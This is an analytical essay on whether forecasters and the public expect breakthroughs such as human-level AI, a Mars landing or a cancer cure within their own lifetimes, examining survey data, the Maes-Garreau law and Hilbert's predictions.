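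Grace responds to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is good evidence that a small group of worried researchers did not produce the figures on risk, but it is weaker evidence about the dates.

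The known gaps in the sample mostly suggest that the survey's dates are too late. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, and they were only 84 per cent as likely as the average invitee to respond. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. If these researchers expect AI sooner, as their chief executives do, a fuller sample would have given earlier dates.

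Surveys of AI researchers may also leave out many doubters, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to go into it. Response rates can't measure this bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises this possibility. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two more general AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, found hardly any systematic differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Forecasts may therefore depend less on the kind of expert than on whether someone has chosen to work on human-level AI in particular.

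### What the median hides

The experts also disagree widely. In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents gave dates centuries away. Someone who was 30 at the time could expect to live to 2040 but not to 2081.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by 2040, AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

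For each question, AI Impacts publishes the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50 per cent. This is not the same as the typical researcher's date. If respondents were split between people who expect AI within ten years and people who expect it in a century, the average could give a date that hardly any of them would choose.

These experts know about AI, but they have no track record of predicting AGI, because it can happen only once. Grace calls the survey's forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

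### Do experts think it will come in your lifetime?

AISafety.info, an introductory website, says that experts on the whole think human-level AI is likely to arrive "in your lifetime". Whether this is right depends on the reader's age and on the survey. The table below shows the chance that it arrives by a person's expected year of death, based on the world's current death rates. The chance is assumed to rise evenly between the published dates.

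| Age now | Expected year of death | Every task, 2023 | Every occupation, 2023 | Adamczewski's combined estimate | Institute's panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2100 | over 50% | 42% | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 2083 | over 50% | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| 40 | 2065 | over 50% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| 60 | 2048 | about 50% | 16% | 20% | 36% |

The summary holds for a 20-year-old, except when the event is the automation of every occupation. For a 40-year-old, it holds under the task question and the panel's forecast, but not under the combined estimate. For a 60-year-old, only the task question gives even odds. The 2024 wave raises the chances at every age, but it changes the conclusion about occupations only for newborns, who can expect to live just past 2098.

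The forecasts in the table may also be too cautious. AI Impacts collected its latest answers before the 18-month period over which Todd scored forecasters, when AI progressed faster than AI experts had predicted. That makes "likely in your lifetime" easier to defend for people in middle age than the 2023 figures suggest, though we can't tell from this how many years earlier the dates should be.

AISafety.info also makes a weaker claim, that human-level AI is plausible within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Every survey in the table supports this. Even the researchers who forecast that every occupation would be automatable by 2116 gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2037, when the great majority of people alive today will still be living.

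## What does the public expect to live to see?

Surveys of experts nearly always ask about calendar dates, but pollsters sometimes ask the public directly what will happen in their lifetime. YouGov's *Moon* (2021) asked 1,312 US adults online, between 7 and 10 May 2021, how likely they thought it was that "the first humans will land on the planet Mars within your lifetime". Eighteen per cent said very likely, 26 per cent fairly likely, and 42 per cent not very or not at all likely, while 14 per cent did not know.

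Younger people were much more hopeful. The years left in this table are averages for Americans aged 26, 45 and 68, roughly the middle of each age group, based on the 2023 death rates used earlier.

| Age | Years left | Very likely | Very or fairly likely | The same, without the don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | about 54 | 28% | 60% | 67% |
| 35–54 | about 36 | 19% | 41% | 52% |
| 55 and over | about 18 | 11% | 35% | 40% |

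### Do people treat their own death as a deadline?

The oldest group has two thirds fewer years left to live than the youngest, but the share who think a landing is likely is only about two fifths lower. Older respondents may seem to ignore how little time they have.

Even if everyone takes the deadline literally, though, the share answering "likely" doesn't have to fall as fast as the years people have left. Suppose every age group holds the same mix of views about when people will reach Mars, and respondents answer "likely" if they expect a landing before they die. The answers would then mean that 35 per cent of Americans expected a landing by about 2039, 41 per cent by about 2057 and 60 per cent by about 2075. A public could easily hold those views, with many people expecting a landing soon and many others very late or never. The share answering "very likely" falls by three fifths, almost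 as fast as the years left.

Polls with stated deadlines show how much difference extra time usually makes. YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026) asked 1,105 US adult citizens in April 2026 whether humans would make contact with alien life within various periods. Twenty per cent thought it would definitely or probably happen within 10 years, 29 per cent within 50, 41 per cent within 100 and 42 per cent within 200. Making the period five times as long, 50 years instead of 10, raised the share by less than half. In the Mars poll, the youngest group had three times as many years left as the oldest, and the share who thought a landing likely was 1.7 times as high. So Americans seem to have responded to their own remaining years at least as strongly as they respond to a pollster's stated deadlines.

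Young people might also be more enthusiastic about space. The 2026 poll helps test this, because YouGov also asked how likely it was that people would "eventually" land on Mars, with no deadline. Among those under 30, 68 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely, compared with 58 per cent of those aged 30 to 44 and 60 per cent of both older groups. Without the deadline, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 8 points instead of 25.

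Older people can even be more optimistic than younger people when the deadline is the same for everyone. In the same poll, 44 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it likely that some people would live permanently in space in 50 years, compared with 33 per cent of those under 30. Older people also gave earlier dates for a permanent colony on the moon, with 26 per cent of over-65s expecting one within 50 years, compared with 14 per cent of under-30s.

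An older poll suggests otherwise. For *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), Pew Research Center asked 1,001 adults by telephone what would happen in the next 50 years. Forty-three per cent of those under 30 expected long-term colonies on other planets, compared with about a quarter of those over 50. The 50-year period was the same for everyone, so the difference must have come from something other than how many years people had left to live.

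Some of the Mars gap may therefore reflect young people's greater enthusiasm. But the "eventually" question is the better comparison because it concerns the same event, and it suggests that the deadline accounts for most of the gap. People under 35 are about as likely to expect the event in their lifetime as eventually, while people over 55 are much less likely to expect it in their lifetime, which makes sense if they are considering how long they have left. The size of the effect is uncertain because the polls are five years apart and use different age bands.

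### Sixty per cent of people is not a 60 per cent chance

The poll's 60 per cent is the share of respondents who chose "likely" from two labels, not a young American's chance of living to see people on Mars. It is only weak evidence of how confident they were. If every respondent's estimate of the chance fell from 55 to 45 per cent, the share who could fairly answer "likely" would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

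Suppose that "likely" means a chance above 50 per cent and that everyone else, including the don't-knows, puts it at 50 or below. If 60 per cent of a group says "likely", the group's average probability could then be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. For the over-55s, 35 per cent of whom said "likely", it could be anywhere from about 18 to 68 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the poll can't prove the young put the chance higher on average, although they very probably did.

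A pollster who wants a figure for the lifetime formula has to ask each person for a probability.

### A cure for cancer

Pollsters have asked people whether they expect a cure for cancer in their lifetime more often than they have asked the same about any machine. On 14 August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,517 US adults how likely they thought it was that "the cure for cancer will be discovered within your lifetime". The answers were 15, 29, 27, 18 and 11 per cent. If these are in the usual order, from "very likely" to "not at all likely" and then "don't know", 44 per cent thought a cure likely and 45 per cent thought it unlikely.

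YouGov had used the same wording in May of that year, when it questioned 4,618 adults (YouGov, 2025), and in March 2021, when it questioned 6,319 (YouGov, 2021). Two earlier polls found much more optimism. YouGov (2019) asked "how likely or unlikely" a cure was, and The Harris Poll's *Majorities of Americans and Canadians Expect to See a Cure for Cancer* (2016) reports the share who expected to see one. A February 2022 YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens is consistent with the less hopeful results from 2021 and 2025.

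| Poll of US adults | Sample | Cure likely in lifetime | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harris Poll, January 2016 | 2,046 | 57% | not given |
| YouGov, June 2019 | 1,167 | 55% | 31% |
| YouGov, March 2021 | 6,319 | 36% | 49% |
| YouGov, February 2022 | 1,000 | 40% | 46% |
| YouGov, May 2025 | 4,618 | 41% | 46% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 3,517 | 44% | 45% |

The 19-point drop between 2019 and 2021 may be partly due to a change in wording. "If at all" reminds people that a cure may never come, while "likely or unlikely" presents both answers equally. The eight-point rise since March 2021 is easier to trust because the question stayed the same and the samples were large.

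Here too, younger people are more optimistic. In 2016, 73 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 expected to see a cure, which implies that roughly half of older adults did. In 2022, about half of those aged 30 to 44 thought it likely, while 58 per cent of people aged 65 and over thought it unlikely. In the same poll, only 37 per cent expected the average American to live longer in 25 years' time, and 28 per cent expected shorter lives. So when most people estimate how long they will live, they probably don't add the extra years that a cohort life table would.

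Nobody in these polls had to say what counts as "the cure". Cancer is many diseases, and doctors can already cure some cases. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO 2017) avoided part of this difficulty by asking about most cancers and setting a fixed period. It found 79 per cent of Americans at least somewhat optimistic that the majority of cancers would be curable within 50 years. The higher figure is no surprise, because the event is easier to achieve and "somewhat optimistic" is a weaker commitment than "likely". Fifty years is also much longer than a 60-year-old respondent can expect to live.

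Americans used to be even more hopeful. In 1969 the polling company Gallup asked people what they expected the world to be like in 1990, 21 years later. Seventy per cent expected a cure for cancer and 18 per cent expected people to be living on the moon, according to *Would you go to the moon?*, a CNN article by Edwards-Levy that draws on Cornell University's polling archive. The average American adult now has more than 30 years left to live, yet a smaller share of adults expects a cure in that longer time.

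### Fixed dates

The public has also been far too pessimistic. Edwards-Levy reports that in 1949 just 15 per cent of Americans told Gallup that "men in rockets" would be able to reach the moon within 50 years. About five years later the share was 38 per cent. In 1957, 12 years before the moon landing, Gallup asked people to guess when it would happen. Around 40 per cent expected it within the next quarter of a century or so, and 14 per cent gave answers that the pollsters filed under "never, silly".

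In its 2014 poll, Pew Research Center asked about five possible developments in the next 50 years, a period that runs to 2064.

| By 2064 | Expect it |
|---|---|
| Custom organs for transplant, grown in a laboratory | 81% |
| Computers making art as good as people's | 51% |
| Teleportation of objects | 39% |
| Long-term colonies on other planets | 33% |
| Human control of the weather | 19% |

The forecast about art became outdated first. Pew's report describes the event as computer art that is "indistinguishable from that produced by humans". Since 2022, anyone has been able to type a description into an image generator and get a picture that many viewers can't tell from an artist's. For pictures, the wait was about a decade. An American who was 70 in 2014 could expect to live until about 2030, so they had a good chance of seeing it. Graduates did worse on this question than the public as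 a whole, since 59 per cent of them thought it would not happen within 50 years.

The same report also mentions computers matching people at music, novels, paintings and other important works of art, and whether they have met that standard is still debatable. When YouGov asked 1,110 Americans in July 2026 how AI compares with people on questions that need creativity, 25 per cent thought AI was better and 37 per cent thought it was worse.

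The share of Americans who expect colonies on other planets within 50 years has barely changed. It was 33 per cent in both 2014 and 2018, and 34 per cent in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 128* (2023), which surveyed 10,329 people. Over that time, the end of the 50-year period moved from 2064 to 2073. Respondents may have pushed back their expected dates by the same amount, or they may take "50 years" to mean the distant future in general. If they do the latter, asking what will happen in their lifetime could work better for younger people, who have at least a rough idea of when they will be old.

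### Artificial intelligence

Pollsters mostly use calendar dates when they ask about AI. In a Public First poll, 55 per cent of Americans said they believe AI will reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Most adults alive today should still be alive then, so most people who gave that answer expect to see human-level AI themselves.

Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. In a poll for the Economist in May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 48 per cent of adults under 45 rated AI as equal to or better than humans at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31 per cent of those aged 45 and over. Younger adults would probably say yes more often if asked whether human-level AI would come "in your lifetime", partly because they rate today's systems more highly and not only because they have longer to live.

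Age matters much less when the question has a fixed date and concerns jobs. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Among those under 30 the figure was 73 per cent, and people aged 65 and over were only slightly less likely to agree.

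*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 18 per cent of US adults said AI already influenced their daily routine heavily and 45 per cent expected it to within five years. Sixteen per cent thought it would never affect them significantly. The question was about changes in respondents' own lives, not a laboratory's first success.

The clearest comparison between the public and people who work on AI comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, both polled in August 2026. In a further survey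 of 7,613 adults in September, 44 per cent expected this.

About a quarter of both staff and the public thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the surveys. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI would be able to do this, with nine in ten staff expecting it by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public.

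Familiarity with AI explains some of the difference in expectations. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 per cent expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96 per cent expected this. They see more of the technology than almost anyone, but they chose to work on it and their employer sells it, so they are not neutral experts.

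The surveys also let people answer "never". Depending on the task, 19 to 40 per cent of US adults chose it, but no more than 2 per cent of staff did. A poll asking whether these tasks would be achieved in respondents' lifetimes could therefore get a "yes" from at most 60 to 81 per cent of the public, even if every respondent were 18.

### The end of the world

Some people expect the world to end in their lifetime. In a 2009 survey of 1,600 people by the Christian research firm LifeWay, described in Baptist Standard's *End of the world?*, 11 per cent agreed with the statement "I believe that the world will end in my lifetime". In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 US adults, 10 per cent believed Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. In 1969, 10 per cent of Gallup's respondents expected all civilisation to end by 1990.

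More recently, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans of various religions, and about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime, according to UC Irvine. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that respondents differed over who or what would cause the end and whether to fear or welcome it. These surveys used different samples and questions, so they don't show that the belief has tripled since 2009. Respondents could also agree with the statement without believing it strongly enough to plan around it.

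These answers give a rough baseline for polls about technology. Between about a tenth and a third of Americans will agree that the world will end in their lifetime, whether they have religion, war or the climate in mind. If a similar share expects some invention to transform the world before they die, that may reflect a feeling that the present is a special time as much as any view about the invention. The 11 per cent of over-55s who thought a Mars landing "very likely" in their lifetime is no larger than the share who told LifeWay that the world would end in theirs.

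## Do forecasters place breakthroughs inside their own lifetimes?

The lifetime formula treats a technology's arrival date and a person's lifespan as independent. But if forecasters pick dates because they hope to be alive for them, the answer to "will I see it?" is partly built into the forecast. The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that forecasters do this.

### A talk in Linz

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at the Ars Electronica festival. Some of Maes's colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes had collected as many public predictions of mind uploading as possible and plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account of the talk is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), the two dates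 matched for every predictor.

Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. The festival catalogue, which Ars Electronica has put online, contains a piece by Maes, but it is about building artificial creatures.

The law comes from technology writer Kevin Kelly's essay *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), which says that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope among people awaiting the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. Garreau thought the tendency extended to other technologies.

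Kelly and a researcher gathered all the singularity predictions they could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. Half of the predictions put the singularity before the predictor's death, assuming that every predictor lived to 100. At current world death rates, fewer than one in 50 people now aged 30 will live that long. Kelly also admitted doing little research on predictions about other technologies.

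The essay offers two explanations. The first is that people hope to escape death. Maes's colleagues believed that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to upload minds, so anyone who survived until then would never have to die. The second is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, especially when change seems to be speeding up, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen in their lifetimes.

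These explanations can be tested against each other, because hope should lead people to predict earlier dates only for technologies they want, while a failure of imagination should do the same for technologies they fear.

### Within a lifetime, or at the end of it?

Under Kelly's law, the predicted dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Maes found, more narrowly, that they bunched near the end of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Simon was 44 and would be 64 at the deadline, so his prediction fits Kelly's law but not the pattern Maes described.

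Forecasters can easily satisfy Kelly's law without thinking about death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a collection of public predictions about human-level AI, in which the median prediction was 30 years ahead. If everyone lives to 80, a forecaster aged 50 or younger who picks a date from that collection at random has at least an even chance of picking one within their own lifetime. If everyone lives to 100, the same is true up to age 70. So if singularity predictions are about as far ahead, Kelly's "half" is no more than we would expect by chance.

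Kaj Sotala, who studied the same collection, checked the broad claim directly. The results appear in the discussion under Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He assumed everyone lives to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, the figure was 19 of 46.

Both shares are below half, so they don't match the "most" in Kelly's law. But they are probably too low, because Sotala included predictors of unknown age only if the dates they predicted were so late that they would obviously be dead by then. This added cases outside a lifetime and none inside.

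### How many dates would fall near death by chance?

The best-known test of the narrower claim is in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Armstrong and Sotala examined 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) were within five years of the predictor's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

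Whether 22 per cent is high depends on how many dates would fall in the ten-year window around death by chance. The graph covers 30 years on either side of expected death. If dates were spread evenly over those 60 years, about 17 per cent of them, or roughly nine of the 55 predictions, would fall in that window. Chance alone would put 12 or more there about one time in five.

An even spread is a crude assumption, because more than a third of the predictions in the collection were 15 to 25 years ahead. For a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80, that range is the window within five years of expected death, so a 60-year-old who picks dates the way everyone else does will pick one in the window more than a third of the time. For a 30-year-old who also expects to live to 80, the window is 45 to 55 years ahead, where there are far fewer predictions. A group of mixed ages could easily have 22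 per cent of its predictions fall in the window without anyone considering their own death.

Sotala also posted individual figures from an earlier version of the test, which show where the dates fell for 37 predictions, at most one per person.

| Predicted arrival of AI, compared with expected death | Predictions |
|---|---|
| More than 25 years before | 5 |
| 16 to 25 years before | 3 |
| 6 to 15 years before | 7 |
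| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 15 years after | 3 |
| 16 to 25 years after | 3 |
| More than 25 years after | 10 |

Thirteen of the 37 predictions put AI's arrival between about 15 years before the forecaster's death and five years after it. This slight bulge could be cited as support for the law, but people in their fifties and sixties would also land there if they said "about 20 years". The largest group expected AI to arrive more than 25 years after their own deaths, including one who expected it 184 years after.

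AI Impacts also tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how far away they placed AI. It used the 65 predictions left in the collection after removing duplicates, survey averages and some other unsuitable entries. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted AI for that year, a 30-year-old would put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old ten years away, giving a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, or almost zero. With so few predictions, the test could have missed a weak tendency, but not a pattern as strong as the one Brooks described.

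A correlation near zero is consistent with Kelly's broader law. If people of every age said "20 years", age and waiting time would be unrelated, yet nearly everyone under 60 would have placed AI within their own lifetime. The near-zero correlation does suggest that something other than forecasters' remaining years determines the dates they give.

### Is human-level AI the right technology to test?

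AI Impacts notes in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that its test may concern the wrong invention. Mind uploading might save a person from death fairly directly, but a machine that can do human work would not. People could therefore be biased about uploading but not about AI.

This objection is fair but weaker for the people Maes studied. They expected superhuman AI to lead to uploading almost at once, so their predicted dates for the two were nearly the same. But many people who predict human-level AI don't share that belief, and some fear the technology. Grouping them with hopeful forecasters could hide a real effect.

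A Swedish survey comes closer to separating hope from fear. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 adults in 2024 whether AI would bring about six developments, and asked those who said yes when each would happen. A negative correlation in the table means older people gave earlier dates.

| Development | Share who expect it | Correlation between age and expected wait |
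|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | −0.07 |
| Mass unemployment | 40.9% | −0.13 |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% | −0.04 |
| Serious harm to democracy | 38.7% | −0.07 |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 33.9% | −0.19 |
| Machines that do every job as well as people | 28.4% | −0.12 |

The link between age and predicted date was statistically significant only for mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, both of which people fear. If people chose dates in the hope of escaping death, the link should have been strongest for medical breakthroughs. Older people gave slightly earlier dates for good and bad developments alike, which fits Kelly's second explanation better than the first.

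Even the strongest of these links is weak, with age accounting for less than 4 per cent of the variation in dates. The survey is also a poor test of whether people think about their own deaths, because its last answer option was "more than 20 years". A 30-year-old who expected something in 2050 and one who expected it in 2150 would have ticked the same box.

### What surveys of researchers add

Public predictions come from people who chose to speak up, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to do so than someone who expects it in 200. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents tended to give dates about a decade later. Surveys are therefore a better place to look for an effect of age.

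Two surveys found that rough substitutes for age had no significant effect on researchers' forecasts. In the 2019 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues compared years since a researcher's first degree with the date by which each of 289 respondents gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used time spent in the field. Both substitutes are imperfect, because people can graduate or change fields late.

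Zhang and colleagues also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity. If researchers were engaging in wishful thinking, those who expected the best results should have given the earliest dates, whatever their age. The survey showed no significant link between expected results and dates. Only whether the question asked for years or for probabilities clearly affected the forecasts, as it had in 2016.

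None of this rules out a bias that all researchers share. If everyone in a field were ten years too hopeful, comparing their forecasts by age or enthusiasm would not reveal it.

### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different pattern, in which forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Of the 95 predictions they studied, 34 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed were clustered in much the same way.

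The usual explanation for predictions of about 20 years is the forecaster's career, not their death. A technology 20 years away is close enough to make today's work on it seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. If so, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old should give the same answer, which roughly fits the near-zero correlation with age.

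Part of the pattern may come from how Armstrong converted statements into dates. He took the middle of any range, so "within 40 years" could become a prediction of AI in 20 years. AI Impacts warned that this method could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Repeating "20 years" isn't always a sign of bias either. If a breakthrough has a constant 3.4 per cent chance of happening each year, the median wait is 20 years now and will be the same in a decade if it still hasn't happened. A forecaster who learns nothing new in that time should give the same estimate again. A forecaster who reports steady progress but never shortens the wait would be suspicious.

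In recent surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait for AI has shrunk, whereas forecasters who always put AI 20 years away would have moved their dates a year later each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how expert forecasts have moved over the past five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

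The latest figures still fall in the familiar range. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a conditional median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, which is 24 and 21 years away. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved to similar dates from much later ones, which suggests something other than the old habit of predicting dates in this range, though the latest figures alone can't show that.

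### The misread column

Because of a misread spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which suggested that expertise did not improve these forecasts. Grace (2016) showed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The spreadsheet had eight columns for how someone had arrived at a prediction, including one labelled "expert authority", but none for whether the person was an expert. The "expert authority" column covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions, but not experts who used a model. It had 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper, and Brooks and four other people appeared in both groups.

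Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, although each is small. People working on general intelligence were the most likely to predict a date a couple of decades away, and outsiders were the least likely, with half of them expecting to wait more than 75 years. These differences show that the original claim of no difference was wrong, but not that the specialists were right. The error doesn't affect the test of dates against lifespans, which used predictors' ages rather than the misread column.

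### A test that could settle it

A better test would follow the same people as they age. Suppose researchers question a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old in 2026 and again in 2036, and both expect to die at 80. The table shows the dates they would give under three simple explanations.

| What sets the date | Aged 30 in 2026 | The same person in 2036 | Aged 60 in 2026 | The same person in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
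| Their own death | 2076 | 2076 | 2046 | 2046 |
| A habit of saying "20 years" | 2046 | 2056 | 2046 | 2056 |
| The same evidence throughout | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

Comparing forecasters of different ages would help show whether they are guided by their expected death or by evidence. Following one person is not enough, because either guide would lead them to keep the same date while the evidence stayed the same. The comparison also helps when the evidence changes, since news about AI reaches young and old at the same time. The researchers would need to ask people how long they expect to live and whether they want the technology, and to include some inventions that could save lives and some that could not. If a forecaster's health got much worse and their predicted date moved earlier with no news about the technology, that would be strong evidence for the law.

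In the closest thing to a test so far, Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey but could match the answers of only 49. The group's 50 per cent date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. Under the Maes-Garreau law it should hardly have moved, and if forecasters always expect the same wait, it should have moved by about three years. But the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant, and the result doesn't favour either explanation.

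The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a larger study, now under way, whose panel will run for three years. That is short for studying the effects of ageing, but if the institute recorded the panellists' ages, it could compare people of different ages straight away.

Some forecasters have changed their AGI dates in ways that their lifespans can't explain. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* describes how the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose life expectancies presumably stayed about the same, moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

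Brooks is a different kind of counterexample. Brooks made a set of technology predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them ever since in *Predictions Scorecard*. One of the possible answers is "Not In My Lifetime", which Brooks defines as after 2049, by which time Brooks would be 95.

### Why a motive doesn't make a forecast false

Even if the law were true and a forecaster dated mind uploading to 2050 purely out of a wish to live forever, uploading might still arrive in 2050. The wish doesn't affect how hard the engineering is, so it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

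A motive can make a forecast less informative. Suppose you think a technology has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within a forecaster's lifetime, and the forecaster then says that it will. How far you should change your mind depends on how much more likely the forecaster was to say so if the forecast is right than if it is wrong.

| Forecaster | Says "yes" if it will arrive in time | Says "yes" if it won't | Your estimate after a "yes" |
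|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Hopeful but informed | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Purely hopeful | 90% | 90% | 40% |

The hopeful but informed forecaster has a 36 per cent chance of saying yes and being right (90 per cent of 40), and a 36 per cent chance of saying yes and being wrong (60 per cent of 60), so a "yes" raises the estimate from 40 to 50 per cent. A "yes" from the purely hopeful forecaster leaves it at 40 per cent. A "yes" would lower the estimate only if the forecaster were more likely to say it when the technology was not coming, and wishful thinking doesn't have that effect.

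Motives can also push dates later, since someone who has built a career on doubting AI has a reason to put it far in the future. If a forecast rests on an argument, such as one based on the trend in the cost of computing, readers can check the argument without knowing the forecaster's age or hopes.

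## How have earlier lifetime predictions turned out?

Mathematics is a good place to start checking old lifetime predictions, because a proof has a date and specialists can usually agree on whether it is correct. The best-known examples come from David Hilbert, perhaps the leading mathematician of the early twentieth century. Around 1920, he reportedly told students at Göttingen which of three unsolved problems they would live to see solved.

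Hilbert told his audience that he was very hopeful of living to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He considered the hardest problem to be showing that 2 to the power √2 (about 2.665) is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and he thought nobody present would live to see that proved.

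| Problem | Hilbert's forecast | When it was settled |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | In Hilbert's own lifetime | 2026, 83 years after Hilbert's death |
| Fermat's last theorem | Perhaps in the youngest listeners' lifetimes | 1994, when a listener who was 18 in 1920 would have been 92 |
| 2 to the power √2 | In nobody's lifetime | 1930, about ten years after the lecture |

Mathematicians solved the problems in the reverse of the order Hilbert expected. In 1900 he had correctly written that problems like the last one would demand entirely new methods, but one came sooner than he predicted. The Russian mathematician Alexander Gelfond found it by 1929 and used it on closely related numbers. Another Russian, Rodion Kuzmin, published the proof for 2 to the power √2 the next year. By 1934, when Hilbert was 72 and still alive, Gelfond and the German Theodor Schneider had each settled the general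 problem.

Hilbert was right that the problem needed a new idea, but that didn't help him much in predicting how long someone would take to have one. Recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis was just as unhelpful for estimating how much work remained.

### How reliable is the Hilbert story?

The usual source is Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert. Cosgrave quotes the passage at length in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. The passage relies on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who became a leading number theorist. Reid writes that Siegel came to Göttingen as a student in 1919 but later refers to Hilbert's "1920 lecture", so even the year of the lecture is uncertain.

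According to Reid, Siegel worked out a proof for 2 to the power √2 soon after Gelfond's breakthrough, wrote to Hilbert about it and reminded him of what he had said in the lecture. This makes the story more credible, because it would put the first mention of the prediction about ten years after Hilbert made it, rather than fifty. Some accounts cite the published text of Hilbert's lectures from 1919 and 1920 instead of Siegel's memory.

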